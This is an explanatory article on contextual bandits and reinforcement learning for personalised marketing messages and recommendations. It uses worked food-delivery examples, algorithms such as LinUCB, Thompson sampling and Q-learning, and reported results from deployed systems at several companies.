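# Contextual bandits and reinforcement learning for personalised recommendation: how delayed and ambiguous customer signals distort what is learned

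## What a personalisation system decides, sees and learns

A personalisation system is software that chooses what each customer of a service sees, such as a message on their phone, the offer at the top of a page, or the next song or article. For a long time marketing teams made these choices by rule, sorting customers into a few groups, then writing and scheduling a message for each group. Many large companies now leave the choice to a program that learns from how customers respond. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) lists Duolingo, LinkedIn, Meta, Netflix and Pinterest among those that have pursued the idea.

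A single message involves many choices. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2026) lists frequency, timing, offer, text and creative design for a promotional email. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) adds the channel (push notification, email or a card inside the app) and splits the text into parts such as greeting, tone of voice and incentive. The system it describes picks an option for each part and sends the closest match in its catalogue. All five authors work for Aampe, which built the system. It serves 150 million users of an app for ride-hailing, food delivery and other services. Similar methods also choose content. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes one that sets the mix of content types, such as music and podcasts, for each Spotify listener.

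### One message a day

Every day at half past five, an imaginary food-delivery app sends each customer either a gentle message ("Three new noodle places deliver to your street"), a pressing one ("Free delivery ends in 20 minutes. Order now!") or nothing. The pressing message is plausible, since *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) lists false urgency among the hazards of food-delivery notifications.

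The *context* is the information about the customer and the moment that the app has when it makes a choice. For example, it is a rainy Thursday, the customer last ordered nine days ago, and she opened two of the last ten messages. The *actions* are the options open to the app, including sending nothing. Researchers often call an action an "arm", after the lever of a slot machine. Bandit problems get their name from the slot machine's nickname, the "one-armed bandit".

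A *policy* is the rule that turns a context into an action. It may always choose the same action in a given context (such as the pressing message when it rains), or it may give each action a probability, written π(a | x) for action a in context x. Suppose that for this customer, on this Thursday, the policy gives the gentle message a probability of 0.6, the pressing message 0.3 and silence 0.1, and the pressing message is drawn. The *propensity* of that choice is 0.3. In the simplest case, all actions have the same propensity. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, study push notifications at their employer, the online marketplace Thumbtack. Their data come from a test that sent five messages at nearly equal rates, so each choice had a propensity of about one fifth.

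The *reward* is the number that the learner is designed to maximise. In the food-delivery app, it is 1 if the customer orders within 24 hours and 0 if she does not. The company's own aim is the *target outcome*, often called the "north-star" metric, which takes longer to measure. An example is the number of orders over the next 30 days. The reward differs from the target outcome for a practical reason, which Lee and colleagues give for their own case. The target outcome arrives weeks after the message, too late to guide a system that learns as it goes. A *proxy reward* is a quicker measurement that stands in for the target outcome.

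At the end of the next day the app's log contains this row:

| Context (x) | Action (a) | Propensity (p) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 17:30, rain; last order nine days ago; opened two of last ten messages | pressing message | 0.3 | 1 |

The Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built and evaluated at Microsoft, stores the same four fields. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), they report that real pipelines get even this simple row wrong. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes override the program's choice by locking a breaking story in place, and a typical system then records only the editors' story. The food-delivery app would have the same problem if a weekly cap on notifications blocked a message after the policy had picked it, and the log showed only that nothing was sent.

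*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released a public log of this kind, containing about 26 million recommendations from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop. Two of the paper's four authors work for the company's research arm. Each row records scrambled customer features such as age, gender and past clicks, features of the item such as price and brand, the item's position on the page, the probability that the system would show it there, and whether the customer clicked.

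### One result for each choice

The Thursday row records an order after a pressing message. It doesn't record what the same customer would have done that evening after a gentle message or no message, and no later data can show this. This is called *partial feedback* because the system observes only the result of the action it took.

Most machine learning programs get fuller feedback than one that chooses messages. A program that sorts photographs into dogs and cats receives the true label after each guess, which shows whether any other guess would have been right. A program that chooses messages gets feedback only on the message it sent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a news site can't learn that a certain group of readers prefers sports to politics without showing that group both, at least some of the time. If the food-delivery app always sends the pressing message on rainy evenings,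 even a million rainy evenings will provide no data on how the gentle message performs in the rain. The log's size can hide this gap because, as Saito and colleagues note, logs contain too many examples of whatever the system already favoured.

The remedy is *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly to learn about it. In the example, the app sends nothing with probability 0.1, even if silence looks like the worst option on present evidence. The results from those evenings, averaged over many similar customers, show how often people order unprompted. They don't show what one customer would have done on a particular Thursday if the app had acted differently.

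Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that exploration can burden people or drive them away, so a system that experiments on them gets far fewer tries than a program that plays a video game against itself.

### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

A company with such a log can fit a model that estimates, from the context, how likely each customer is to order tonight. Even an excellent estimate can be of little help in deciding whom to message. Someone who orders every Friday gets a high score, so an app that messages its highest scorers will mostly reach people who were about to order anyway. To choose well, the company needs to estimate the outcome of every action, including sending nothing. In slides about its own messaging system, Netflix asked whether members would have watched the show even if the company had not contacted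 them. Its solution was to estimate the outcome under each option and send a message only when that should leave the member more satisfied than no message.

A *contextual bandit* is a method for making that choice. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), a Yahoo! Labs paper about Yahoo's front page, describes the procedure in rounds. In each round, the program observes the visitor and the available articles, picks one article, and receives a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. It then adjusts how it chooses based on that single result before the next visitor arrives.

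Some invented rates show what the adjustment aims at. Suppose that, of 100 customers in the context above, 12 order within a day after a gentle message, 15 after a pressing one and 11 after silence. The policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then earns, on average,

0.6 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.128

orders per customer per day. A policy that always sends the pressing message earns 0.15. The app does not know these rates at the start, and bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate them and how they explore meanwhile. A bandit that does its job will end up sending mostly pressing messages.

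A contextual bandit judges each message by that message's own reward and assumes that today's action does not affect tomorrow's context. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states this assumption as the condition that the probability distribution of the next context is the same whatever the program did before. The assumption is close to true for a website that serves a stream of strangers, but doubtful for an app that writes to the same person every day. Gazi and colleagues say that such repeated decisions about one individual are unlikely to form a bandit problem. For example, a pressing message on Thursday may lead the customer to switch off notifications, which changes the context the app meets on Friday.

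*Reinforcement learning* drops the assumption. (Many authors use the term for the whole field and treat the bandit as its one-step case.) *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes the standard setting as a sequence of contextual bandits in which each context, called a *state*, depends on the earlier states and actions. The learner therefore credits an action with both its immediate reward and its effect on later rewards. In the example of the 100 customers, the pressing message brings in three more orders tonight than the gentle one. If it also makes five people switch off notifications, and each of them places one order fewer over the following month, a bandit with a 24-hour reward counts only the three extra orders. A reinforcement learner whose horizon covers the month can in principle also count the five lost orders.

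If the company gave the bandit a longer reward, such as orders over 30 days, the reward would capture some of the loss. But it would then be hard to tell how much each of the thirty daily messages contributed to that month's orders, and the value of Thursday's message would still depend on what the app sends on Friday. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), who all hold posts at Spotify, describe the same problem there in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. Recommending a podcast for the first time may be worth much only if the system recommends it again later. They also observe that companies almost always train recommendation systems on short-term measures, even though those systems govern relationships that last for months.

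Papers on these systems often call a method *model-free*, meaning that it does not estimate how the customer's state changes. A model-based learner for the food-delivery app would first estimate those changes, such as how often a pressing message leads to muted notifications or how the gap between orders grows after a week of silence, and then work out the best policy from those estimates. A model-free learner uses logged experience to estimate directly how much reward tends to follow each action in each state, or else adjusts the policy itself towards whatever earned more. It may still use a statistical model to do so, including a very large neural network. The usual argument for learning a model is that it reduces the number of interactions needed, since, as Murphy notes, model-free methods can need a great many before they find a good policy. A bandit has no changes of state to model,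 and Gazi and colleagues call a bandit method "model-based" when it fits an explicit model of the reward.

### What the app can record

Customers seldom say what they think. Ratings and likes are rare, so, as Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, explain, most systems learn from behaviour that customers produce for reasons of their own. For the food-delivery app the common signals are these:

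| Signal | When it arrives | Some things it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Open | seconds to hours | interest; clearing the screen |
| Click | seconds to hours | a wish to order; curiosity; a slip of the thumb |
| Viewing time | minutes | pleasure in the menu; trouble finding the delivery fee |
| Purchase | minutes to weeks | she wanted the meal; she would have ordered anyway; she gave in |
| Cancellation | minutes to months | a late courier; second thoughts; a tighter budget |
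| Unsubscribe | any time | dislike of the messages; too many of them; a move to another town |
| Silence | only when the app stops waiting | no interest; an unseen message; an order next week |

No response is by far the most common signal. In the ZOZOTOWN log for the shop's full range, customers clicked on 0.35% of recommendations when the system chose at random and 0.50% when it used a learning algorithm.

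Companies often combine several signals into one reward. Abboud and colleagues weight each event by how strongly it predicts a goal such as a purchase. They divide how often the event occurs when the goal follows by how often it occurs when the goal does not follow, then take the natural logarithm. If views of a restaurant's page are three times as frequent when the goal follows, they get a weight of ln 3, about 1.1. An event that is equally frequent in both cases gets a weight of zero.

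The signals can change by very different amounts. Jeunen and colleagues, who also work for Aampe, tested the company's system on 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app, a random tenth of whom kept getting the app's usual messages. Over the first four months, days on which a user opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3% relative to that tenth, while days with a purchase or similar event rose by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 0.24 points. Part of the gap is probably because few visits to an app begin with a notification, so even a large percentage rise in those visits adds little to the total. Still, a team that looked only at opens would have judged the effect of its messages very differently.

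The reward is a recorded event, and the learner is optimised as if that event were the desired outcome. The log has a 1 for Thursday's order, but no field for whether the customer enjoyed the meal, would have ordered without the message, or ordered because the countdown made her anxious. Customers with opposite feelings can leave identical rows, which push the policy in the same direction. More data makes the estimated order rate more precise but does not show why customers ordered or how they felt. A better algorithm does not help either, because it only gets better at producing whatever the reward counts. Murphy describes the general case, in which a learner maximises its reward and the result is still not what its designer wanted.

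## How a contextual bandit chooses and learns

While the food-delivery app is finding out which message works best, some of its choices will cost it orders. A gentle message loses 0.03 orders on average, because it brings 0.12 where the pressing message would have brought 0.15, and silence, at 0.11, loses 0.04. *Regret* is the total of these losses. Li and colleagues, in their paper on Yahoo's front page, define it over T rounds as

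R(T) = E[ Σ rₜ(a*ₜ) ] − E[ Σ rₜ(aₜ) ],

where a*ₜ is the action with the highest expected reward in round t, aₜ is the action the algorithm chose, and E is the average over chance. The policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 earned 0.128 orders per customer per day, so its regret grows by 0.022 a day for each customer, or 22 orders a day for a thousand of them.

Because feedback is partial, a company can't measure its regret directly from its log. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) ran a bandit at their employer, the American retailer Target, and had to estimate the bandit's regret with a separate model of clicks (*Designing for the Next Click*).

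### How the best guess gets stuck

The obvious rule, called *greedy*, is to send whichever message has done best so far. Suppose the app first sends each message 20 times, and the gentle one brings four orders and the pressing one brings one. The pressing message's result is bad luck, but with a true rate of 15%, it will bring at most one order in 20 sends about 18% of the time. A greedy app now sends only the gentle message. As results come in, the estimate for the gentle message falls from 20% towards its true 12%, which is still well above the 5% estimate for the pressing message. The app therefore never sends the pressing message again, and its estimate stays at 5%. In general, a greedy app corrects an overestimate by continuing to use the action, but it may never correct an underestimate because it stops collecting results for that action.

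The simplest fix is *ε-greedy*, which picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best. It prevents permanent lock-in, but it wastes trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, 400 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, and the third could still be the best, yet ε-greedy gives both the same number of random trials.

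### LinUCB

LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced, directs its exploration towards actions with uncertain results. The name combines "linear" with "upper confidence bound". For each customer it does the following:

1. It writes the context as a list of d numbers, x. For example, x might hold a constant 1, a 1 for rain or 0 for dry weather, and the days since the last order.
2. For each action a, it fits a linear regression to the occasions when the app chose that action. The regression yields a weight for each number in x. The predicted reward is xᵀθ̂ₐ, which means each number times its weight, added up.
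3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives the score xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).
4. It chooses the action with the highest score and observes the reward r.
5. It updates the chosen action only: Aₐ becomes Aₐ + xxᵀ, bₐ becomes bₐ + rx, and the new weights are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ.

The matrix Aₐ records how often the app has used action a in each kind of context. It starts as the identity matrix and bₐ starts at zero, which keeps the weights small while there is little data. Suppose the context contains only the constant and the rain indicator, and the app has sent the pressing message on 80 dry evenings and 3 rainy ones. The square root in the bonus is then 0.11 on a dry evening and 0.50 on a rainy one. With α set to 0.2, the bonus adds 2 percentage points in dry weather and 10 in the rain. So the app will try the pressing message on a rainy evening even if its predicted order rate is several points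 below that of a message with a long record in the rain. One more rainy send lowers the rainy figure to 0.45 and leaves the dry one at 0.11.

The setting α controls how much the app explores, and LinUCB is greedy when α is zero. The value of α given by the theory can be too cautious in practice, so Li and colleagues tuned it on one day of data. Clicks during learning rose with α at first and then fell, because the app missed good articles when α was low and showed poor ones on too many visits when it was high.

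### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's possible success rates and explores by drawing from these distributions.

Suppose message A has brought 12 orders from 100 sends and message B has brought 3 from 20. The app starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution for each message's order rate, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Each order adds one to the first number and each send without an order adds one to the second, giving Beta(13, 89) for A and Beta(4, 18) for B. For the next customer, the app draws one rate at random from each distribution and sends the message with the higher draw.

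| Message | Orders from sends | Distribution | Mean | 95% range | Chance of being sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 from 100 | Beta(13, 89) | 12.7% | 7–20% | 28% |
| B | 3 from 20 | Beta(4, 18) | 18.2% | 5–36% | 72% |
| B with a worse record, against the same A | 1 from 20 | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 1–24% | 26% |

A greedy app would send B every time because B has the better record, but Thompson sampling still gives A 28% of the sends. The difference is clearer in the last row, where B has one order from 20 sends. A greedy app would drop B, while Thompson sampling would keep sending it to about a quarter of customers, because B's true rate could still be 15% or 20%. If B went on to bring only 10 orders from 200 sends, its share would fall below 3%. As Russo and colleagues point out, the chance that Thompson sampling picks an action equals the probability, given the data so far, that the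 action is the best one. In their example of three actions, these probabilities are about 82%, 0% and 18%.

To use context, the app can keep a distribution over regression weights instead of a single rate and draw a set of weights for each customer. Li and colleagues note that LinUCB's θ̂ₐ and Aₐ⁻¹ can serve as the mean and spread of such a distribution.

A poorly chosen starting distribution can make the algorithm favour untested messages. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 50%, far above the order rate of any real message, so the draw for a new message C would beat A's 87% of the time until C's first results arrived. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at their employer, the games platform Roblox, where results take hours to reach the algorithm that picks each game's thumbnail. They use a starting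 distribution that gives a new thumbnail a fixed chance, such as 10%, of beating the current best. In a 20-day test, the share of views that went to losing thumbnails fell from 64.1% to 50.6%. The old system also erased the record of every existing thumbnail whenever a new one arrived, so part of the gain probably came from keeping those records.

### The news experiment of 2009 and two recent systems

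Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the main panel had shown these visitors a randomly chosen article. They used 4.7 million events from 1 May to tune each algorithm and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May to compare them. They replayed the log rather than running LinUCB live, and counted an event only when the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen. They reduced more than a thousand facts about each visitor, such as age, location and past reading, to six numbers.

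The table gives click rates relative to random choice for visitors who would get the current best guess, with exploration confined to a separate share of the traffic.

| Algorithm | All the data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring the reader | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, ignoring the reader | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, using the reader's features | 1.769 | 1.262 |
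| LinUCB, separate regression per article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, with some weights shared across articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's best-known result is a 12.5% gain in clicks, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of it came from using information about the reader, since plain ε-greedy reached 1.769 with the same features. When both methods ignored the reader and had plenty of data, the better exploration method made no difference. With 1% of the data, exploration mattered more than features. Better exploration alone added 9.7%, features alone added 2.3%, and the version of LinUCB that shares weights across articles gained 20.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gaps deserve little weight. The large ones suggest that crude exploration is good enough for a busy site but not for a company with many messages and few responses.

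*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, eight of whose ten authors work for Spotify, describes a bandit that chooses the mix of music and podcasts on a home page built for more than 600 million users. A small neural network predicts, for each possible mix, the chance that the listener will stream something from the resulting page. The system usually picks the mix with the highest prediction and explores only 1.5% of the time, using ε-greedy. The team tried exploring all mixes evenly, but many suited nobody, so the system now explores near each listener's past habits. In a live test against a mix based on the listener's last 90 days, the bandit raised streams per podcast recommendation shown by 36.6%, streams per recommendation overall by 3.93%, and total minutes by 1.28%. Spotify put the system into service in March 2025. Its reward is 1 if the listener streams anything from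 the page, which the paper describes as a focus on short-term engagement.

LinUCB is still in use. At Target, Rath and colleagues used it to choose and order seven panels of recommended products from 18 candidates, for visitors who mostly had not logged in. In a live test of almost two weeks, they compared it with a fixed order that was the same for every product category. Clicks were 4.9% higher with LinUCB on the website and 2.4% higher in the app, while orders were 2.8% and 0.23% higher respectively. The bandit came to favour two panels, "Users also viewed" and "Discover more options", so a better fixed order might have captured some of the gain.

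### Messages built from parts

A marketing team has far more possible messages than Target has panels. With five tones, six offers and eight sending times, the food-delivery app has 240 combinations. If it treats each combination as a separate action and wants 500 trials of each, it needs 120,000 sends. If it learns about tones, offers and times separately, each send counts as a trial of one tone, one offer and one time, so 4,000 sends are enough to try every option at least 500 times.

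Abboud and colleagues used this approach at Aampe, with Thompson sampling for each part of the message. Wheeler argues for it on the company's behalf in *Contextual bandits and how learning systems actually behave*. A system that learns "text 17 beats text 23" has to start again whenever the marketing team rewrites its texts. But if it has learned that a customer responds to a certain tone and offer, it can make a sensible guess about a new text on the first day.

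Scoring each part of a message separately requires less data, but it assumes that the parts work more or less independently. An urgent tone may help when free delivery really ends tonight and annoy people when there is no offer. A learner that scores tone by itself averages the two cases and may get both wrong. The app can also learn about pairs of parts, but this requires more data.

Zhu, An and Ji (2026), in *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions*, tested a related idea on public records of film, music and beauty-product preferences. Their method first picks a theme such as genre or mood, then a tag within the theme, then an item. It cut regret over 10,000 rounds by 4.5% to 31.0% when combined with neural-network bandits. With LinUCB, it cut regret by 31.6% on films but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Grouping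 the films instead of their tags brought much smaller gains. So the benefit depends on having descriptions that predict what people like. A marketing team that labels its messages by tone can't assume that its labels do this.

### Learning from many customers or from one

The bandits at Yahoo and Target *pool* data across customers, so what one visitor does changes the predictions for everyone with similar features. The alternative is to learn about each person separately.

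Pooling data across customers helps because each customer supplies very little. By the usual statistical standards, the app needs about 2,000 sends of each message to tell an order rate of 12% from one of 15%. A customer who gets one message a day would take eleven years to supply that much data, and by then both she and the restaurants would have changed.

Pooling can hide lasting differences between people who look alike in the data. Suppose three quarters of the customers in some context order at a rate of 17% after the pressing message and 11% after the gentle one, while the other quarter order at 9% and 15%. The averages are 15% and 12%, so a pooled bandit sends everyone the pressing message and gets 15 orders per 100 customers. Giving each person the message that suits them would bring 16.5. Wheeler objects to pooling because the policy drifts towards whatever works best for most people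 in a group, even for a customer who has repeatedly responded better to something else.

*Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) offers some evidence that such differences matter. On 45.8 million visits to Yahoo's front-page panel, its algorithm did better with separate weights for each user than with one set for all. But the test measured clicks on news, which are much more frequent than purchases. A pooled system can also narrow the gap by including a person's history in the context, such as how many of the last ten gentle messages were followed by an order.

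Most designs that learn per person combine the two by using the population as a starting point. Suppose 12% of all customers order after a gentle message, and one customer has ordered after 6 of her 20. If the app gives the population figure the weight of 100 sends, its estimate for her is (12 + 6) / 120, or 15%. With a weight of only 20 sends, the estimate is (2.4 + 6) / 40, or 21%. The right weight depends on how much people really differ. *IntelligentPooling* (2020), a form of Thompson sampling for health apps, estimates this weight from the variation between users and within each user's own record. In a simulation built from health-app data, its regret was 26% lower than that of the best existing method. Abboud and colleagues fill in a customer's missing data from similar users. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026), on the fantasy-sports service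 Dream11, learns for small groups rather than individuals, and these groups inherit results from the larger groups containing them.

A good starting point does not create more purchases to learn from. The app's estimate for a customer who orders twice a month will stay close to the population average for a long time, unless the app also learns from opens, clicks and page views. Wheeler describes using these small behaviours at Aampe. Per-person learning therefore tends to make a system rely more on proxy rewards.

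### What low regret guarantees

Regret provably grows slowly under certain conditions. For LinUCB, Li and colleagues give a regret bound proportional to √(KdT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of actions, d the length of the context and T the number of rounds. When the number of rounds quadruples, the bound only doubles, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The result requires that the set of actions is fixed and that the expected reward is a linear function of the context. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives regret bounds for Thompson sampling without context, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior.

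These guarantees measure regret against the best policy that uses the same context and actions. In the example of the hidden quarter, a pooled app that always sends the pressing message has no regret, although a better-informed one would get 16.5 orders instead of 15. Regret also counts only the reward the company supplied, so with a 24-hour reward, orders lost later in the month add nothing to it.

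In a field study, the same algorithm favoured different actions when it was given different rewards. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and used Thompson sampling to choose among six speaking styles. (Three of the four authors work for CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company.) They tested three rewards, each for about 480 conversations. When the reward was a visitor's rating of at least 6 out of 7, the robot most often spoke at normal speed and in detail. When the reward was a farewell or thanks at the end, it most often spoke at normal speed and briefly, and when the reward was a conversation of at least two turns, it most often spoke slowly and briefly. Fast, detailed speech succeeded in 60% of 117 conversations when success meant two turns, but in none of eight when success meant a farewell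 or thanks. The runs took place on different days and floors, so some of these differences may come from the visitors.

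## How reinforcement learning accounts for later effects on the customer

A bandit with a 24-hour reward can lose the company most of the orders that its messages could have brought in over a customer's lifetime. Suppose a customer has notifications switched on, and a daily pressing message brings in an average of 0.05 orders a day, with a 1% chance each day that she turns notifications off for good. A daily gentle message brings in 0.04 orders a day, with a 0.2% chance. The bandit chooses the pressing message because it brings in more orders a day. But with pressing messages, the customer keeps notifications on for an average of 1 / 0.01 = 100 days and places an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 orders. With gentle messages, she keeps them on for an average of 1 / 0.002 = 500 days and places 500 × 0.04 = 20 orders.

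The gentle message needs time to catch up:

| Period | Orders with daily pressing messages | Orders with daily gentle messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 30 days | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 60 days | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 180 days | 4.18 | 6.05 |
| Customer's lifetime | 5 | 20 |

At 30 days the pressing message is still 12% ahead. A company that aimed for orders over 30 days would therefore choose it, even with perfect measurement, and would lose 15 of the 20 orders in the long run.

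### States, discounting and Q-values

A *state* is a context that today's action can change. The example has two states, notifications on and notifications off. A *transition* is the move from one day's state to the next day's, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A pressing message moves the customer from "on" to "off" with probability 0.01.

States in real systems hold much more. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues describe a system at their employer, LinkedIn, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022). The system decides when to send notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Its state includes the number of unseen notifications on the app's icon, the number sent in the past 24 hours, the user's last visit and the number of visits over the past week. The method assumes that the state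 contains everything in the past that affects the future. If three messages yesterday make today's message more annoying, the state has to include yesterday's count.

The learner maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk according to how far away it is:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per day, an order 30 days from now counts as 0.74 of an order today, and if γ is 0.9, it counts as 0.04. In the example, the reinforcement learner chooses the gentle message only if γ is above 0.971, so with γ set to 0.9 it will send pressing messages, just as the bandit does.

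The *value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Take γ = 1, which works here because every customer eventually turns notifications off and the sum stays finite. If the app sends gentle messages from tomorrow onwards, the values for today are

Q(on, gentle) = 0.04 + 0.998 × 20 = 20.00

Q(on, pressing) = 0.05 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.85.

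A single pressing message gains 0.01 orders today and loses 0.16 later, a net loss of 0.15. These amounts depend on what the app does afterwards. If it sent pressing messages from tomorrow onwards, the total would be 5.00 orders with a pressing message today and 5.03 without one. Today's message would then reduce orders by only 0.03, because there would be fewer future orders to lose.

### Two ways to learn

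*Q-learning* estimates these values from records of single steps. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′, and the learner applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The reward plus the best value available from the next state gives a fresh estimate of Q(s, a), and the old estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards it. Suppose that the current estimates are 10 for the pressing message and 12 for the gentle one, with η = 0.1 and γ = 1. If a pressing message brings an order and the customer keeps notifications on, the fresh estimate is 1 + 12 = 13, and the value for the pressing message rises from 10 to 10.3. If she turns notifications off without ordering, the fresh estimate is 0 and the value falls to 9. The app does not have to follow anyone for 500 days. It needs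 to learn how often each message leads to "off" by the next day, and how much "on" is worth. Since real systems have far too many states for a table, they use a neural network to estimate the values, which makes the method a *deep Q-network*.

*Policy-gradient* methods skip the values and adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, five of whom work for the Russian internet company VK, use the classic version, REINFORCE. Its update is

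θ ← θ + η Σ γᵗ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, Rₜ is the return from step t onwards, and the last term is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. Every action in a customer's history becomes more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. A gentle message followed by 20 orders gets four times the push of a pressing message followed by 5. Individual histories vary enormously, so the learner needs a great many of them before the average push points the right way.

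### Learning from the company's own log

Either method could learn by trial and error on live customers. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), also from LinkedIn, explains why the company avoids this. A half-trained learner could send too many notifications and damage users' trust, and nobody knows in advance how long the training would take. Companies therefore mostly use *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a new policy on a log from an earlier one and uses only the finished policy on customers. LinkedIn's log covered one week and a small percentage of users, for whom the existing policy sometimes acted at random.

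A policy gradient method assumes that customer histories come from the policy being trained, so it has to reweight data logged under an older policy. If the old policy sent a message with probability 0.3 and the new one would send it with probability 0.6, that record counts double. The weights multiply along a history, so thirty such days in a row would give one customer a weight of about a billion. YouTube's recommender kept only one of these factors for each step. Matveev and colleagues keep several, which raised their estimate of the reward per session, but they tested this only on past data.

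Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest estimate among the available actions, which is often too high. A live learner can correct the error by trying the overrated action, but an offline learner can't, so the error remains and spreads to earlier states whose values are calculated from it. Yuan and colleagues trained 128 policies on the same simulated data with different settings, and only 38 beat the policy that had collected the data.

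*Conservative Q-learning* adds a penalty to the training:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action).

The penalty is large when some other action has a much higher value than the logged one, so training lowers high values that the log does not support. Prabhakar and colleagues tested Q-learning with and without the penalty on live LinkedIn users. They compared both versions with an older system that predicted visits and clicks and sent a notification when the combined score passed a threshold.

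| Change from the older system | Q-learning alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | not significant | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate on notifications | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Without the penalty, the learner sent more notifications and lost active users, although its reward included a deduction for each notification. LinkedIn released the version with the penalty to all its users.

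### What deployed systems gained

YouTube was an early large user of reinforcement learning, and by 2019 it had a recommender that learned by policy gradient from logged data, as Yuan and colleagues note. The same year, Google researchers published SlateQ, a form of Q-learning for pages that show several items at once. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 videos from 100, too many to estimate a value for each set, so SlateQ estimates a value for each video and weights it by how likely the viewer is to choose that video.

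LinkedIn's Q-learning system for non-urgent notifications decides every few hours whether to send one, and gets a reward of 1 if the user visits before the next decision. The previous system predicted how much a notification would raise the chance of a visit and sent it if the rise passed a threshold, which engineers tuned in live tests lasting one to three weeks. In a week-long test, the Q-learning system raised visits by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. Clicks per notification rose by 4.53%, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. Better timing probably explains part of the gain, since visits rose even with fewer notifications.

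*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou used a slower reward, the time until a user comes back. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked for Kuaishou. The system's action is to choose eight weights, which set how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other responses count when the app ranks videos. The system receives one return time per session and applies discounting only between sessions. Return times depend heavily on the day of the week and on people's habits, so the system divides each one by a prediction for that session and trains separate policies for more and less active users. It also learns from watch time and other immediate reactions, because return times alone are too sparse.

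The team compared this with a standard search for good weights. After more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users rose 0.2%, and the share of users who returned the next day rose 0.053%. Much of the gain appeared between day 80 and day 100, so a one-month test would have missed it. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* describes a later Kuaishou system that assigns a value to the whole relationship between a viewer and a video's author. The 2025 paper reports a 0.021% rise in weekly retention in a two-month test on a fifth of users.

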